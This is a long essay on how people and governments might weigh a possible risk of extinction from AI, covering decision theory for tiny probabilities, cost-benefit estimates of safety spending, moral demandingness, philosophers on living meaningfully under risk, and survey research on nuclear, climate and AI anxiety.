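Even people with high estimates could get under a cut-off by describing the danger differently. If a 10% risk over ten years is spread evenly, the chance of extinction on any given day is about one in 35,000, which is below Buffon's threshold. Someone who considered each day separately would ignore the risk on every day, and so ignore the whole 10%. Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that every theory of this kind is flawed because it makes a person's choices depend on how they divide up the possibilities.

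Pruss (2022) suggests repairing the cut-off by applying it to policies instead of single decisions. A ten-mile drive carries a risk of death of about one in nine million, so a driver who looked only at today's journey would never fasten a seat belt. Over 500,000 miles the risk is about one in 180, and a policy of never wearing a belt looks foolish. Similarly, a person deciding whether to ignore AI should consider the risk over all the years they would ignore it.

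Other faults are harder to repair. Barrington points out that people who use a cut-off treat a small risk and a much smaller one as equal. Under Buffon's cut-off, it wouldn't matter whether the chance of extinction was one in a billion or one in 20,000, though the second means 400,000 expected deaths. Under the simplest form of the rule, a free lottery ticket with a tiny chance of winning is also no better than no ticket. Kosonen examines several more careful versions and finds that each one either makes a person prefer an option that is worse in some respect and better in none, makes them rank options in a circle, or lets a trader charge them for something they could have kept for free.

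Another of Kosonen's examples shows how expected value can lead, in plausible steps, to accepting offers like the mugger's. You have one year to live, and the devil offers you ten years instead, with a 0.1% chance of immediate death. You accept. He then offers 100 years for another 0.1% reduction in your chance of getting them, and you accept again. After 50,000 such trades, you have been promised an unimaginably long life but have less than one chance in a billion trillion of getting it. To avoid this, you would have to refuse one of the trades, even though each multiplies the prize by ten at almost no extra risk. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call theories that refuse such a trade "timid" and theories that accept them all "reckless".

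Recklessness does not guarantee consistency either. Kosonen describes a variant of the St Petersburg game in which a person who accepts every such gamble will pay $50 now to stop themselves from paying $100 later. A person can avoid the muggers by placing an upper limit on how good or bad an outcome can be, but this implies that saving some very large number of people for certain is better than an almost certain chance of saving any larger number. Kosonen calls the debate inconclusive.

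A 1% risk of extinction from AI is above every plausible cut-off for ignoring small probabilities, but the chance that one person's effort will make the difference may be below some of them. The figure for a $10,000 gift is one in 10 billion, which is far below the cut-offs of Buffon and Condorcet but about 200,000 times Monton's. A small donor who used Buffon's or Condorcet's cut-off could therefore accept that the danger is real and still disregard the chance that their own gift will make the difference.

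### When everybody decides that their share is negligible

Kosonen's best objection to that decision is a case in which an asteroid is heading for Earth and 100,000 people each control a missile with a one-in-20,000 chance of destroying it. If they all fire, the asteroid has less than a 1% chance of getting through. But each person's chance of success is below Buffon's cut-off, so if they all follow his rule and firing has any downside for them, nobody fires and everyone dies.

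A defender of cut-offs could say that people should consider what they can achieve together. Kosonen accepts this, but replies that people then can't use a cut-off to dismiss AI risk either, since a large enough group plausibly can make a noticeable difference. Expected value handles the missile case without a special rule, because even the last person to fire, when the other 99,999 missiles are already on their way, saves about 2,700 lives in expectation.

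A population in which everyone calmly gets on with life could neglect the danger from AI in the same way. Each person correctly judges that they can do little, so nobody acts, even though they would gladly have paid to reduce the danger. Calm doesn't cause this failure, since the owners of the missiles could be relaxed and still fire, or terrified and still wait for somebody else to do it. Societies usually deal with such problems by taxing everyone a little and making rules that bind everyone, neither of which requires citizens to devote their lives to the cause.

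### What a government should spend

A government can act for the whole group, so its duty can be much greater than any one citizen's. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the cost-benefit test that American agencies use for road safety. They propose measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, at a cost to the United States of less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume these measures would make a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people 0.1 percentage points less likely.

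In such a catastrophe, an American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying. The measures therefore lower each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, which saves 181,500 of the country's 330 million people in expectation. The Department of Transportation's lowest value for a statistical life is $7 million, so the benefit is about $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays immediately and gets all the benefit after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion, which still exceeds the cost. About four-fifths of the benefit goes to Americans already alive.

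The least well-supported figure is the 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley base it on their judgement that the measures would surely prevent a catastrophe in at least one out of 1,000 worlds like ours. If the reduction were only 0.06 points, the benefit would no longer cover the cost, though their other assumptions are deliberately cautious. AI accounts for only a small part of that cost, at most $10 billion. On the same valuation, that spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about one in 65,000.

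The same figures show why a good public investment need not be a private duty. If $400 billion prevents five million expected deaths worldwide, each life saved costs $80,000, which is a bargain for a government that values each of its citizens' lives at millions of dollars. A private donor who wants to save as many people as possible could save a life with malaria nets for about $4,000. But the $400 billion would cost each American only about $120 a year if everyone paid an equal share.

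Shulman and Thornley avoid relying on future generations because they think that argument would justify too much. If the loss of all future people outweighed everything else, a government should cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for minuscule reductions in risk, and perhaps build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. Voters would remove a government that did this. They think longtermists should instead ask governments to fund whatever passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Longtermists can also try to persuade the public to pay for extras such as refuges, and if the public agrees, governments should fund those too.

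Jones (2025) reaches much larger sums in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average person, more than the country's annual output of about $85,000 per person. Jones's main case assumes a 1% chance of extinction after ten years, and that spending could remove at most half of this risk. It also assumes that spending an entire year's output would remove a quarter of the total risk. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of national output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation gives no weight to future generations.

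For an average American, 15.8% is about $13,000 a year, enough to change how most people live. Jones tried 10 million other combinations of assumptions, and the average was 8.1%. In a third of them, the best amount was zero, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. With the other assumptions of the main case, a risk of 0.1% would justify no spending, so a risk can be "nonzero" but too small to justify a tax. Doubling the risk from 1% to 2% raises the best share only from 15.8% to 23.2%, which gives some support to the commenter under Hanania's post who thought 2% and 17% called for similar policies.

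Jones's main case implies spending more than $4 trillion a year in the United States, whereas Shulman and Thornley budget about $1 billion a year for AI. The figures differ mostly because Shulman and Thornley priced particular measures, while Jones calculated how much would be worth spending if money worked as well as he assumed. Nobody has a list of AI safety projects that could usefully absorb trillions of dollars. Jones told Gilson (2026), who writes for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number is. His calculation supports higher government spending more strongly than it supports the 15.8% figure.

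### A risk that other people didn't accept

Someone who is content to live with a 5% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe can accept that risk only for themselves, just as a climber may choose a dangerous route but may not force a stranger to come along. Most of the people AI could kill have never been asked whether they accept the risk, and many of them are children.

Jones calls the same problem an enormous externality, a cost that falls on people who have no part in the decision. If a company's next model adds a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, and each life is valued at $10 million, the added risk to Americans alone amounts to a cost of $3.3 billion. The company pays none of it. Jones suggests that governments might tax AI chips and spend the money on safety research.

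The lack of consent matters most for the people who create the danger. Most moral traditions treat endangering others as worse than failing to rescue them, so an engineer whose work adds to the risk can't excuse it by saying that their contribution is small or that they accept the risk for themselves. The lack of consent gives everyone else a reason to complain and to support rules that would stop companies from taking such risks without permission. It less clearly obliges them to devote their lives to the problem, since they are among the people being wronged.

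Slowing AI down would also affect people who hadn't agreed to it. If Bostrom is right, some patients would then die of diseases that an earlier superintelligence could have cured. This weakens the objection from consent but doesn't cancel it, because those patients would die of their illness and not of something a company had done to them.

### How much morality can demand

Gowers describes how fear of a demanding conclusion can keep a person from thinking about a subject. He had resisted reading about extinction from AI partly because he worried about the responsibilities it might force on him. He wondered whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years, he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce that chance. He remembered avoiding Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* in the same way, after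 hearing that nobody could read it and not become a vegetarian. He never read it, and he went on eating meat with only slight discomfort.

If Gowers has a duty to act, it comes from the danger and what he could do about it, so he can't remove it by declining to read the book. But the fear also assumes that once someone admits a duty, it can grow without limit. Many philosophers deny this, and think people may give their own families, friendships and projects more weight than a neutral observer would, even when their time and money could do more good elsewhere.

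If giving about $4,000 to fight malaria saves a life, a person who had to do as much good as possible would already be giving away nearly everything beyond what they needed to keep working. Someone who accepts that conclusion can consistently argue for devoting their life to AI, or to whatever else does the most good, but anyone who rejects it for malaria needs to explain why AI is different.

One possible explanation involves Gowers's grandson. Devotion to one's family usually limits what one owes to strangers, but extinction would kill the family too, so here the same devotion seems to demand more. How much more depends on how far one person can change the probability. If Gowers lowered the probability of extinction by one in a billion, he would reduce the boy's risk of death by as much as shortening a car journey by 150 metres. Nearly all the benefit would go to the other eight billion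 people, and the usual limits apply to what he owes them. A grandfather who gave up every weekend with the child to achieve that reduction would leave the child worse off.

These limits deserve suspicion because the people who draw them also benefit from them. A limit that allowed everyone to do nothing would fail in the asteroid case. The less demanding duties are hard to object to, such as learning enough to vote sensibly, giving some money to whichever cause seems best, and refusing work that makes the danger worse. Doing only this much becomes harder to justify as a person's influence grows. Someone who could realistically save thousands of people in expectation would need a much better reason to decline than someone who could save a fraction of one.

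When Gowers finally read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he finished it within 24 hours. He has since written a long post encouraging others to take the subject seriously, but says he is still far too uncertain to tell them what to believe. Tsimerman was more worried and gave up his research. He also saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed, so he may have sacrificed less than it appears.

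## Whether life can be enjoyed with the risk in mind

A person who has done what they think they should about the risk from AI may still wonder whether it makes sense to enjoy evenings, friends and holidays when there is, say, a 10% chance that everyone will be dead within ten years. The Christian writer C. S. Lewis answered a similar question about nuclear weapons, and a member of a web forum has reposted his essay as helpful to people worried about AI.

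Lewis (1948), in *On Living in an Atomic Age*, told his readers to live as they would have in the sixteenth century, when plague visited London almost every year, or in an age when Vikings might land and cut their throats any night. He argued that they and everyone they loved were going to die anyway, many of them unpleasantly, and that scientists had only added one more chance of an early death to a world already full of them. If the bomb did come, he wanted people to be teaching, listening to music, bathing the children or playing darts with friends when it fell, not "huddled together like frightened sheep".

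Lewis's argument is a good reply to someone who says that life is pointless because AI might kill them, since they were always going to die and could still enjoy life last year. But if the argument leaves out how likely the new danger is and how soon it could come, it would work equally well against worrying about a 90% chance of dying next week. At 10% over a decade, the yearly risk is about the ordinary death rate of American men aged 59, most of whom presumably still enjoy life. Lewis's advice is sound at that level of risk, but partly because the risk is no higher, a condition he doesn't mention.

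### When nobody is left to carry on

Plague and Viking raids left survivors to bring up the children and finish the cathedrals, but extinction would leave nobody. Lewis raised this objection himself and answered that humanity was doomed anyway, since physicists expect all the suns to run down. "Nature is a sinking ship," he wrote, and the bomb could only hasten the end. He conceded that the passengers would still care if the boiler might blow up now, but he thought they would be less desperate than passengers who had expected to arrive somewhere.

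A reader of the reposted essay rightly objected that it matters a lot whether humanity dies out thousands or millions of times sooner than it otherwise would. If humanity could last another million years, extinction in 2036 would prevent about 40,000 generations. Humanity's eventual end doesn't make those generations worthless, just as a person's certain death doesn't make their next 40 years worthless.

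Lewis thought his cheerful advice depended on religion. He argued that someone who believes nature is all there is can't wholeheartedly enjoy love or music, because they must regard both as accidents of colliding atoms. They could defy the universe and live by human values, but those values would be accidents too. He resolved this by concluding that people are spirits from outside nature. The same forum reader mocked the idea that love loses its value when described as atoms, and most people who know some physics still seem to fall in love. But someone without Lewis's faith can keep only his answer to individual death, and needs a different answer to the loss of humanity's future.

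### What depends on people living after us

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives the best reason to think that extinction threatens a good life in a way that ordinary death doesn't. In *The Afterlife*, two lectures later published in the book *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) uses "afterlife" to mean that other people will go on living after he has died. He doesn't believe that anyone survives their own death.

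He asks you to suppose that you will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. You wouldn't lose a day of life, yet he expects that you would be dismayed and that much of what you do would seem less worth doing. People look for a cure for cancer although they may die before anyone finds it. They would be less keen if the cure would probably never come, or would help patients for only a few years. Few people would want children who would die within a month of their parents. Novelists and historians might wonder whom they were writing for.

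Part of this dismay is about the early deaths of people you love. To set that part aside, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has given birth for 25 years. Everyone can live out their natural life, but nobody will come after them. People sink into apathy and even lose interest in sex. The narrator, an Oxford don, tries to take pleasure in books, music, food and wine, and rarely succeeds. Scheffler finds this kind of reaction plausible. He suggests that people may enjoy even a novel or an excellent meal as part of a life that has its place in a continuing human history.

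Scheffler then points out that everyone now alive will be dead fairly soon, and that world leaders don't treat this as a crisis. The infertile world differs only in that no new people will replace them, and this would be a catastrophe. He concludes that in some respects the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival. He thinks this is because our own activities depend on those strangers for much of their point, not because we are secretly unselfish.

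This directly answers Lewis. Cancer research is still worth doing if you know that you will die, because others can finish it and benefit from it, but not if you know that everyone will die. Scheffler allows some exceptions, though, so even on his argument certain extinction would not obviously end enjoyment. People in an infertile world would still want relief from severe pain, and friendship would probably still matter to them, perhaps more than before. In the asteroid case, he thinks activities aimed at comfort and pleasure are the least likely to suffer.

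### The replies of Wolf and Frankfurt

Scheffler mostly predicts how people would react to news of humanity's coming extinction, while the philosopher Susan Wolf asks how they should react. According to a review of *Death and the Afterlife* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she accepts that the news would be disorienting at first but sees no good reason people shouldn't eventually "snap out of it". They could still make beautiful things, learn and help one another.

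Wolf and Scheffler disagree about a scene in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* in which nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Scheffler thinks the scene is funny because the end is billions of years away. He thinks Alvy might have a point if the universe were due to end soon after Alvy's own death. Wolf thinks Alvy should do his homework in either case.

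Harry Frankfurt, another philosopher, replies that many things matter to people for their own sake. Altshuler, in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, quotes Frankfurt's example of an artist who could find great satisfaction in producing a marvellous painting, string quartet or novel even if nobody would be alive to admire it a month after their death. Frankfurt also expects people to differ in their responses to the end of humanity, according to Oxford University Press' *How the Afterlife Matters*, a set of study questions on the book. If he is right, one novelist's picture of universal gloom doesn't reliably show how any particular person would feel.

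Altshuler is not persuaded by the painting. He imagines Frankfurt alone on an island that will sink soon after he dies, with a quill and a scroll but no chance of a reader. Frankfurt might still think philosophy valuable in itself, but Altshuler suspects that most people in his position wouldn't do the hard work of writing it down. But the island never has any readers, whereas a writer in Scheffler's doomed world would have readers for the rest of their life, so the example is better evidence that writers need an audience than that they need a future one.

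In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Timmerman imagines Alice, who is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, and only the guests will ever see it. Halfway through, she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same people will enjoy the sculpture just as much, so Timmerman thinks it would be a mistake for her to value the work less. He adds that most people spend their time on projects like this, meant for people already alive. Someone who had to give up a project for future generations could often find another that was about as meaningful.

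Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, raises a separate objection to Scheffler's claim that future people matter more to us than our own survival. He imagines a traveller crossing a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. Losing the apples would be a nuisance, and then losing the oranges would be fatal, but the oranges aren't more valuable, since the traveller could have lost them first. In the infertile world, people face the loss of future generations on top of their own deaths, so their despair can't show which matters more to them. This objection seems correct, but it doesn't undermine Scheffler's main point. Someone's life could lose much of its meaning if humanity had no future, even if they cared more about their own survival.

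### From certain extinction to a 10% chance

Scheffler, Wolf and Frankfurt mainly discuss an end that is certain. Scheffler compares how we react to our own deaths with how we would react if we were equally sure that humanity was about to disappear. He also writes that human life could end suddenly and catastrophically at any time, but that he normally takes for granted that it will go on. So a small risk doesn't demoralise him, and the effect he describes must begin at some probability between that risk and certainty.

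One reason to scale down his argument is that worthwhile projects often fail anyway. If a line of cancer research has a 20% chance of leading to a treatment, a separate 10% chance that nobody will be left to use it lowers the figure to 18%. Researchers already accept much greater uncertainty when they decide what to study. Kauppinen (2014), in *Flourishing and Finitude*, argues that such activities need only a "realistic prospect" of making a positive difference to later people, meaning roughly that they would make one in most of the ways things could easily turn out. A project that passes this test without the risk from AI will usually still pass it if that risk is 5% or 10%.

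How much a project loses also depends on how far off its benefits are and whether the risk continues. The table shows the chance that anyone will be alive to benefit if there is a 10% risk over the next decade and none afterwards, and if there is a 10% risk every decade.

| Years until the project pays off | 10% risk in the next decade only | 10% risk in every decade |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90% |
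| 50 | 90% | 59% |
| 100 | 90% | 35% |
| 300 | 90% | 4% |

Someone who believes the last column has good reason to be discouraged about planting an oak wood for the twenty-fourth century, but very little reason to be discouraged about teaching a child to read. Kauppinen calls the period that affects an activity's point its "meaning horizon", and thinks this horizon is always limited. He says his motivation wouldn't change if he learned that humanity would end in 3,000 years.

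The case against scaling down is that Scheffler is writing about confidence, which people may lose all at once. Suppose a man learns that there is a 10% chance his wife has been lying to him for years. His happiness in the marriage would fall by more than 10%, because it depended on not having to wonder whether she was honest. Confidence in humanity's future might work the same way, so that even a 5% doubt would spoil things that nobody had known depended on that confidence.

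On the other hand, parents know that their child could die young, and few of them love the child less or stop planning for its future. Doubt about humanity's survival may be more like this than like doubt about a spouse. None of these philosophers has evidence about which comparison is closer. Hiller recommends that they work with social scientists, since how much people value future generations is an empirical question.

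The relevant probability may also be higher than the probability of extinction. Kauppinen reports an argument by the philosopher Mark Johnston that survival alone would not be enough to give our efforts a point. It would not do so, for example, if people lived on only as docile food for aliens. The same would presumably be true if an AI kept a few humans alive with no say in their future. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is much likelier than extinction, as Shlegeris does, may therefore need to use the probability of takeover here.

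Extinction by AI would also differ from both of Scheffler's cases because it would probably kill you too. You might never live through the slow decline that James describes, but you would lose years of your own life as well as the future of everyone else. A question that Scheffler credits to the philosopher Niko Kolodny can help you tell how much each loss matters to you. Would you rather die sooner and have humanity survive long after you, or live to old age and have humanity die out when you do? Anyone who picks the earlier death cares about more than their own lifespan, so a 10% risk means a greater loss to them than the 4.5 years of life a young adult would lose on average.

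The risk of extinction seems to weaken the reasons for doing most things roughly in proportion to its size, even if some people's feelings don't follow that pattern. At 10%, almost everything that was worth doing still is. Enjoyment is affected even less, since meals, music and friends give most of their value as they happen. Scheffler's argument is least convincing about them, even when extinction is certain.

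A person can rationally enjoy life despite the risk without being shallow or disrespectful to the people who might die. A surgeon who laughs over lunch isn't indifferent to the patient she lost that morning. Timmerman argues that it can be fitting to lament the end of humanity even if it makes nobody's life worse overall, so a person can feel sorrow about the future and still live well now. Enjoyment becomes wrong if it takes the place of something a person ought to be doing, but most people can do what they ought to and still have plenty of free time.

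### The mood of an age

Other people influence a person's attitude to extinction. In *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, Torres (2026) uses "existential mood" to mean a public mood that comes from the answers people take for granted to questions such as whether humanity can die out, how likely that is, whether it could happen soon and whether it is inevitable in the end. The title comes from a political scientist's reply when Torres asked him, in about 2017, how he was.

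By this account, nearly everyone in the West believed for most of history that humanity was indestructible. Christians thought human extinction was not part of God's plan. In the early 1850s physicists discovered the second law of thermodynamics and realised that it would one day make the Earth uninhabitable. A sense of inevitable doom then spread among intellectuals. In 1903 the philosopher Bertrand Russell lamented that all human achievement would be buried under "the debris of a universe in ruins".

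Lewis's sinking ship expresses this mood. He tried to calm people about a nearer, uncertain, preventable end by pointing to a remote, certain one that nobody could prevent. The danger from AI is also nearer, uncertain and preventable, so his calm about the remote end doesn't transfer well to it. Torres's questions are also useful to someone who feels hopeless. If that person feels as though extinction is inevitable and close but estimates its probability at 10%, they have probably taken the mood from the people around them and not from the estimate.

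### How some people with high estimates approach it

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks catastrophe is more likely than not, but he still holds that "Normal Life is Worth Living". A normal future could still happen, and he thinks being unready for it would cause stress long before it arrived. People who live as though they had no future also lose their ability to relate to others, and find it harder to admit a mistake because they have staked so much on being right.

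Mowshowitz doesn't recommend living for pleasure. He says it can be fun for a day, a month or perhaps a year, but then it feels empty and you come to dread the future. Lewis also thought such a life would fail, but he blamed a belief about atoms, whereas Mowshowitz predicts how it would feel, which people can check against their own experience. He does suggest doing the most important things on your list early and giving fun a somewhat higher priority. He accepts that people differ, but he would rather "go down fighting" himself.

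Soares and Yudkowsky have each published advice for people who find the danger hard to live with. Yudkowsky's is about staying sane, and Soares's is that your mood doesn't have to match the state of the world. Both expect disaster unless people stop building superintelligence, so their advice can't depend on the risk being small. Misery doesn't make the world safer, but the best argument for Soares's advice is that even without AI, anyone whose mood reflected all the deaths in the world would never have had a good day.

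Moods can still be informative, though, so the advice works better as permission to be cheerful than as an instruction to feel nothing about the danger. Someone who trained themselves to feel nothing might not notice when the danger grew or when they had a chance to help.

Elon Musk has said that even if AI turned out badly, he would like to be alive to see it. This curiosity doesn't depend on the outcome, so it is a reliable source of enjoyment. Scheffler's concern is almost the opposite, because it is about what happens after we are no longer there to see it.

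Each of these attitudes depends on assumptions that a reader may not share. The entries below are partly inferred, because none of these men explained his view under these headings.

| Whose attitude | Control | Probability | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | Worry gives people none | Matters little, because everyone dies and the universe will end anyway | Act honourably and mercifully, even at the risk of extinction |
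| Mowshowitz | Most people have little now but may have more later | High, but a normal future is possible | Help if you can, and take care not to make things worse |
| Soares and Yudkowsky | Humanity could still stop, but despair doesn't help it to | Very high, and the advice would hold at any level | Work on the problem without owing it your misery |
| Musk | The outcome is something to watch | A bad outcome is possible | The remark mentions none |

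The differences in the "Control" column hardly matter for someone with no influence over AI, who can adopt whichever attitude suits their temperament. They matter much more for Musk, because his company builds some of the most capable models, and his curiosity can't justify a risk that other people haven't accepted.

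## Keeping worry in proportion

*Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 Cold War studies, mostly surveys of Americans, of how ordinary people lived with the threat of nuclear war. On average, people in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three, and people in Chicago at one in two. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving such a war as poor. Fiske concluded that people were in effect giving themselves a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear attack. Yet they seldom worried about it. Although 77% wanted both sides to freeze their arsenals, most never signed a petition or wrote to a politician.

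A one-in-three risk spread over 40 years is about 1% a year, the same as a 10% risk over ten years, so most people who accepted Hubinger's figure could probably carry on much as before. But these Americans, like the graduates the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed, may not all have meant their answers literally. Some of the calm Fiske found may have come from people who didn't really believe the risk was one in three.

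Fiske compares the average citizen under the threat of nuclear war to a friend with cancer who has a one-in-three chance of dying, believes she can't change the odds, and goes on with her normal life. Some people call the friend brave, and others say she is in denial. Fiske argues that staying fairly calm and inactive isn't irrational if you are right that nothing you do would make a difference. She also warns worried researchers not to assume that everyone else must be suppressing the same fear, because most people weren't thinking about nuclear war.

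### How common the fear was

Young people's answers to surveys about the threat of nuclear war depended heavily on how researchers asked. *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War* (Beardslee, 1986) reviewed these surveys, and the table shows five of them.

| Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 356 students in the Chicago area, 1983–84 | What problems face the world? | About a fifth raised nuclear war or nuclear energy |
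| American boys in their last year of high school, 1982 | How often do you worry about nuclear war? | 31% often, up from 7% in 1976 |
| 913 Californians aged 11–19, 1983 | How worried are you about each of 20 things? | 58% worried or very worried about nuclear war, which ranked third after a parent's death and bad grades |
| Over 1,000 students in Toronto, 1984 | How often do you feel fear or anxiety about nuclear war? | 8% almost every day |
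| 6,851 Finns aged 12–18 | What are your three main fears? | 81% named war |

Someone could quote the Finnish figure to show that the young were terrified, or the Chicago figure to show that they were fine. A person can name war as a main fear and still rarely think about it, so the Toronto question, in which respondents reported how often they felt afraid, is the most useful for judging how much people suffered.

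### Concern and despair

Frequent worry didn't always go with poor mental health. In California, the students who worried most about nuclear war scored better on self-esteem and adjustment than the others. They had talked about it with their parents more often and were more hopeful that people could prevent it. The Toronto students who felt afraid every day were also more likely to think they could influence politics.

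*Nuclear Despair and Nuclear Concern among U.S. High School Seniors* used a national survey to score students separately on "concern" and "despair", and found that the two scores were almost unrelated. Concerned students tended to be interested in government and to believe that citizens could affect it, while despairing students tended to have low self-esteem, feel alienated from politics and show signs of poor mental health. A single score for "nuclear anxiety" would therefore not distinguish a student who was organising a petition from one who had given up.

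Adult activists resembled the concerned students. According to Fiske, they thought about nuclear war for several minutes a day, and some studies found them more worried and angrier than other people but less hopeless. They believed that citizens could prevent a war but that nobody could survive one. Survivalists, who built shelters and stored food, believed that people could survive a war but not prevent it. They thought war was likely but reported little worry.

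A recent British study suggests that believing in your own influence doesn't always protect you from distress. *Disentangling Climate Worry and Psychological Distress* (Helminen, Jokela and Elovainio, 2026) analysed data on 34,318 people over time. Those who thought that individuals can affect political decisions seemed most vulnerable to the climate crisis's effects on mental health. This may be because people who believe they could help feel guilty when they don't. The study did find that, of the beliefs it examined, a belief in responsibility had the clearest connection with distress.

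### Whether the fear makes people ill

Beardslee wrote in 1986 that no study had shown the nuclear threat causing serious mental illness, and that no large study had tried to find out. A Finnish team later came closer to an answer. In *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders*, Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues (2004) questioned teenagers in the weeks before the 1991 Gulf War and contacted them again in 1995. At the follow-up, 42% of those who had feared nuclear war at least once a week scored high enough on a screening test to suggest a common mental disorder such as anxiety or depression, compared with 24% of those who had reported no such fear.

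The fear came first, as we would expect if it caused the illness. But an anxious teenager may fear nuclear war because they fear most things, and the same temperament could make them ill at 21. Poikolainen and colleagues tried to account for this by adjusting for general anxiety and other traits. The frequent worriers' odds of a disorder were still about twice those of students who never worried, although general anxiety was a stronger predictor than fear of war. They gave the screening test only in 1995, so some students may already have been unwell in 1990 without having sought treatment. Despite their paper's title, they accept that the fear could be a sign of an underlying vulnerability rather than a cause of illness.

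Most studies can't show whether the worry or the poor mental health came first. Hajek, Kretzler and König (2022), in *Fear of war and mental health in Germany*, surveyed 3,091 adults in March 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were more likely to show signs of depression, but everyone answered only once, so the depression might have caused the fear.

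Research on climate anxiety has the same difficulty. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites a survey of people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, in which 75% said the future frightened them and 45% said worry about the climate harmed their daily functioning. *Anger as a Bridge* reports that people whose climate anxiety interfered with their lives were less satisfied with life, but climate anxiety no longer predicted satisfaction once the analysis took general anxiety into account. *Estimating the impacts of climate distress amongst an Australian youth population* similarly suggests that climate distress may be part of a habit of worrying about many things.

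Helminen and colleagues followed the same people over time and found that beliefs about the climate predicted later distress, and distress predicted later beliefs. If fear of AI works the same way, a person who is already low may find predictions of extinction more convincing, and then feel lower because of them. Someone whose estimate jumps during a bad month has reason to wait until they have slept properly before trusting the new number.

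### What surveys of AI anxiety measure

There is much less research on fear of AI, and most of the available figures do not separate fear of human extinction from worries about jobs, faked videos or privacy. In a 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, as Infobae reported. Concern grew faster among people aged 18 to 29, from 29% in 2022 to 55% in 2026, according to CBS News' *How can people manage anxiety caused by artificial intelligence?* (2026). Thriveworks, a therapy company, found that about one in four Americans named AI as a source of anxiety.

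Academic studies have a similar problem. Researchers often use the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, which asks people to rate their agreement with 21 statements from 1 to 7. According to *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism*, which applied the scale to music students, eight statements are about learning to use AI, six about AI replacing people's jobs, four about its risks to society and three about humanlike AI. None of the four groups is specifically about extinction. Someone terrified of extinction but untroubled by learning to use AI or by job losses would score at most 63 out of 147, while someone who dreaded only learning to use AI could score 69.

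The scale is reasonable for studying people at work, its usual purpose. In 2026, *AI self-efficacy and anxiety among university teachers* also used it, and *Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Levels Among Healthcare Professionals* combined earlier results from hospitals and clinics. But a high average score in these studies is very weak evidence of fear of extinction, and there seems to be no established scale for that fear.

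Fear of extinction and fears about nearer harms call for different responses. A translator who is losing clients may need savings and a new skill, and a teenager whose classmates have faked a picture of her needs the school or the police to act. Neither would get much help from a discussion of P(doom). The available evidence suggests that the nearer fears are more common. In January 2026 therapists were mostly hearing about the fear of becoming useless at work, according to Mediafax's *Munca în era AI*. Even after Coxon's resignation, Sha Sajadieh, who leads Stanford's AI Index, said that most distress about AI concerned more immediate problems.

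### What therapists heard in autumn 2026

Extinction came up more often that autumn. In October Asharq Al-Awsat carried an Arabic version of a New York Times report on therapy clients' anxiety about AI. Rachel Wood, a therapist who studies the psychological effects of technology, had asked a group of psychologists at a workshop in Oregon whether their clients raised existential fears about AI, and about half said yes. A psychologist with only one such client could say yes, so this doesn't show that half of their clients were afraid. The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* quoted Candice Thompson, who treats technology workers in Silicon Valley, as saying she had "never seen an existential threat like this" in her career. Other clients were enthusiastic about AI.

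One person in the report was a 32-year-old mother of three in New Hampshire with obsessive-compulsive disorder. After reading the latest predictions of doom and learning that people were using AI to make sexual images of others without their consent, she thought about AI almost constantly for days. She said her mind tricks her into believing that she will be safe if she keeps thinking about a danger. Her therapist helped her break the cycle by reminding her that some things are outside her control and that worrying about them won't help.

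The best-tested treatment for this kind of worry is cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which people learn to examine frightening thoughts and change the habits that keep them going. Many randomised trials support it for generalised anxiety disorder, in which people can't stop worrying about many things. The closest thing to a tested treatment for fear of extinction may be CBT for distress about climate change. *Experiences of undergoing internet-delivered cognitive behavioural therapy for climate change-related distress* (Lindhe, Berg and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with nine people who had completed eight weeks of an online version, which it says had already shown promise. This research is still at an early stage, and *Digital Training for Mental Health Promotion in Young People* (Fleck, Wasmus and colleagues, December 2025) is the plan for a trial that would mainly test whether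 a larger one was feasible. A therapist who uses CBT for fear of extinction by AI is therefore relying on its success with other kinds of anxiety.

### The advice and the evidence for it

Jenny Matthews, a therapist interviewed by CBS News, puts limiting exposure to AI news first, since it is "kind of everywhere right now". A natural experiment from the Cold War gives this some support. In November 1983 American television showed *The Day After*, a drama about the aftermath of a nuclear war. Fiske reports that people thought about nuclear war more afterwards, and some worried more, but the effect on their thoughts faded within several weeks. People who hadn't watched the film also thought about nuclear war more, so the publicity probably mattered more than the film itself. The film had no measurable effect on which nuclear policies people supported.

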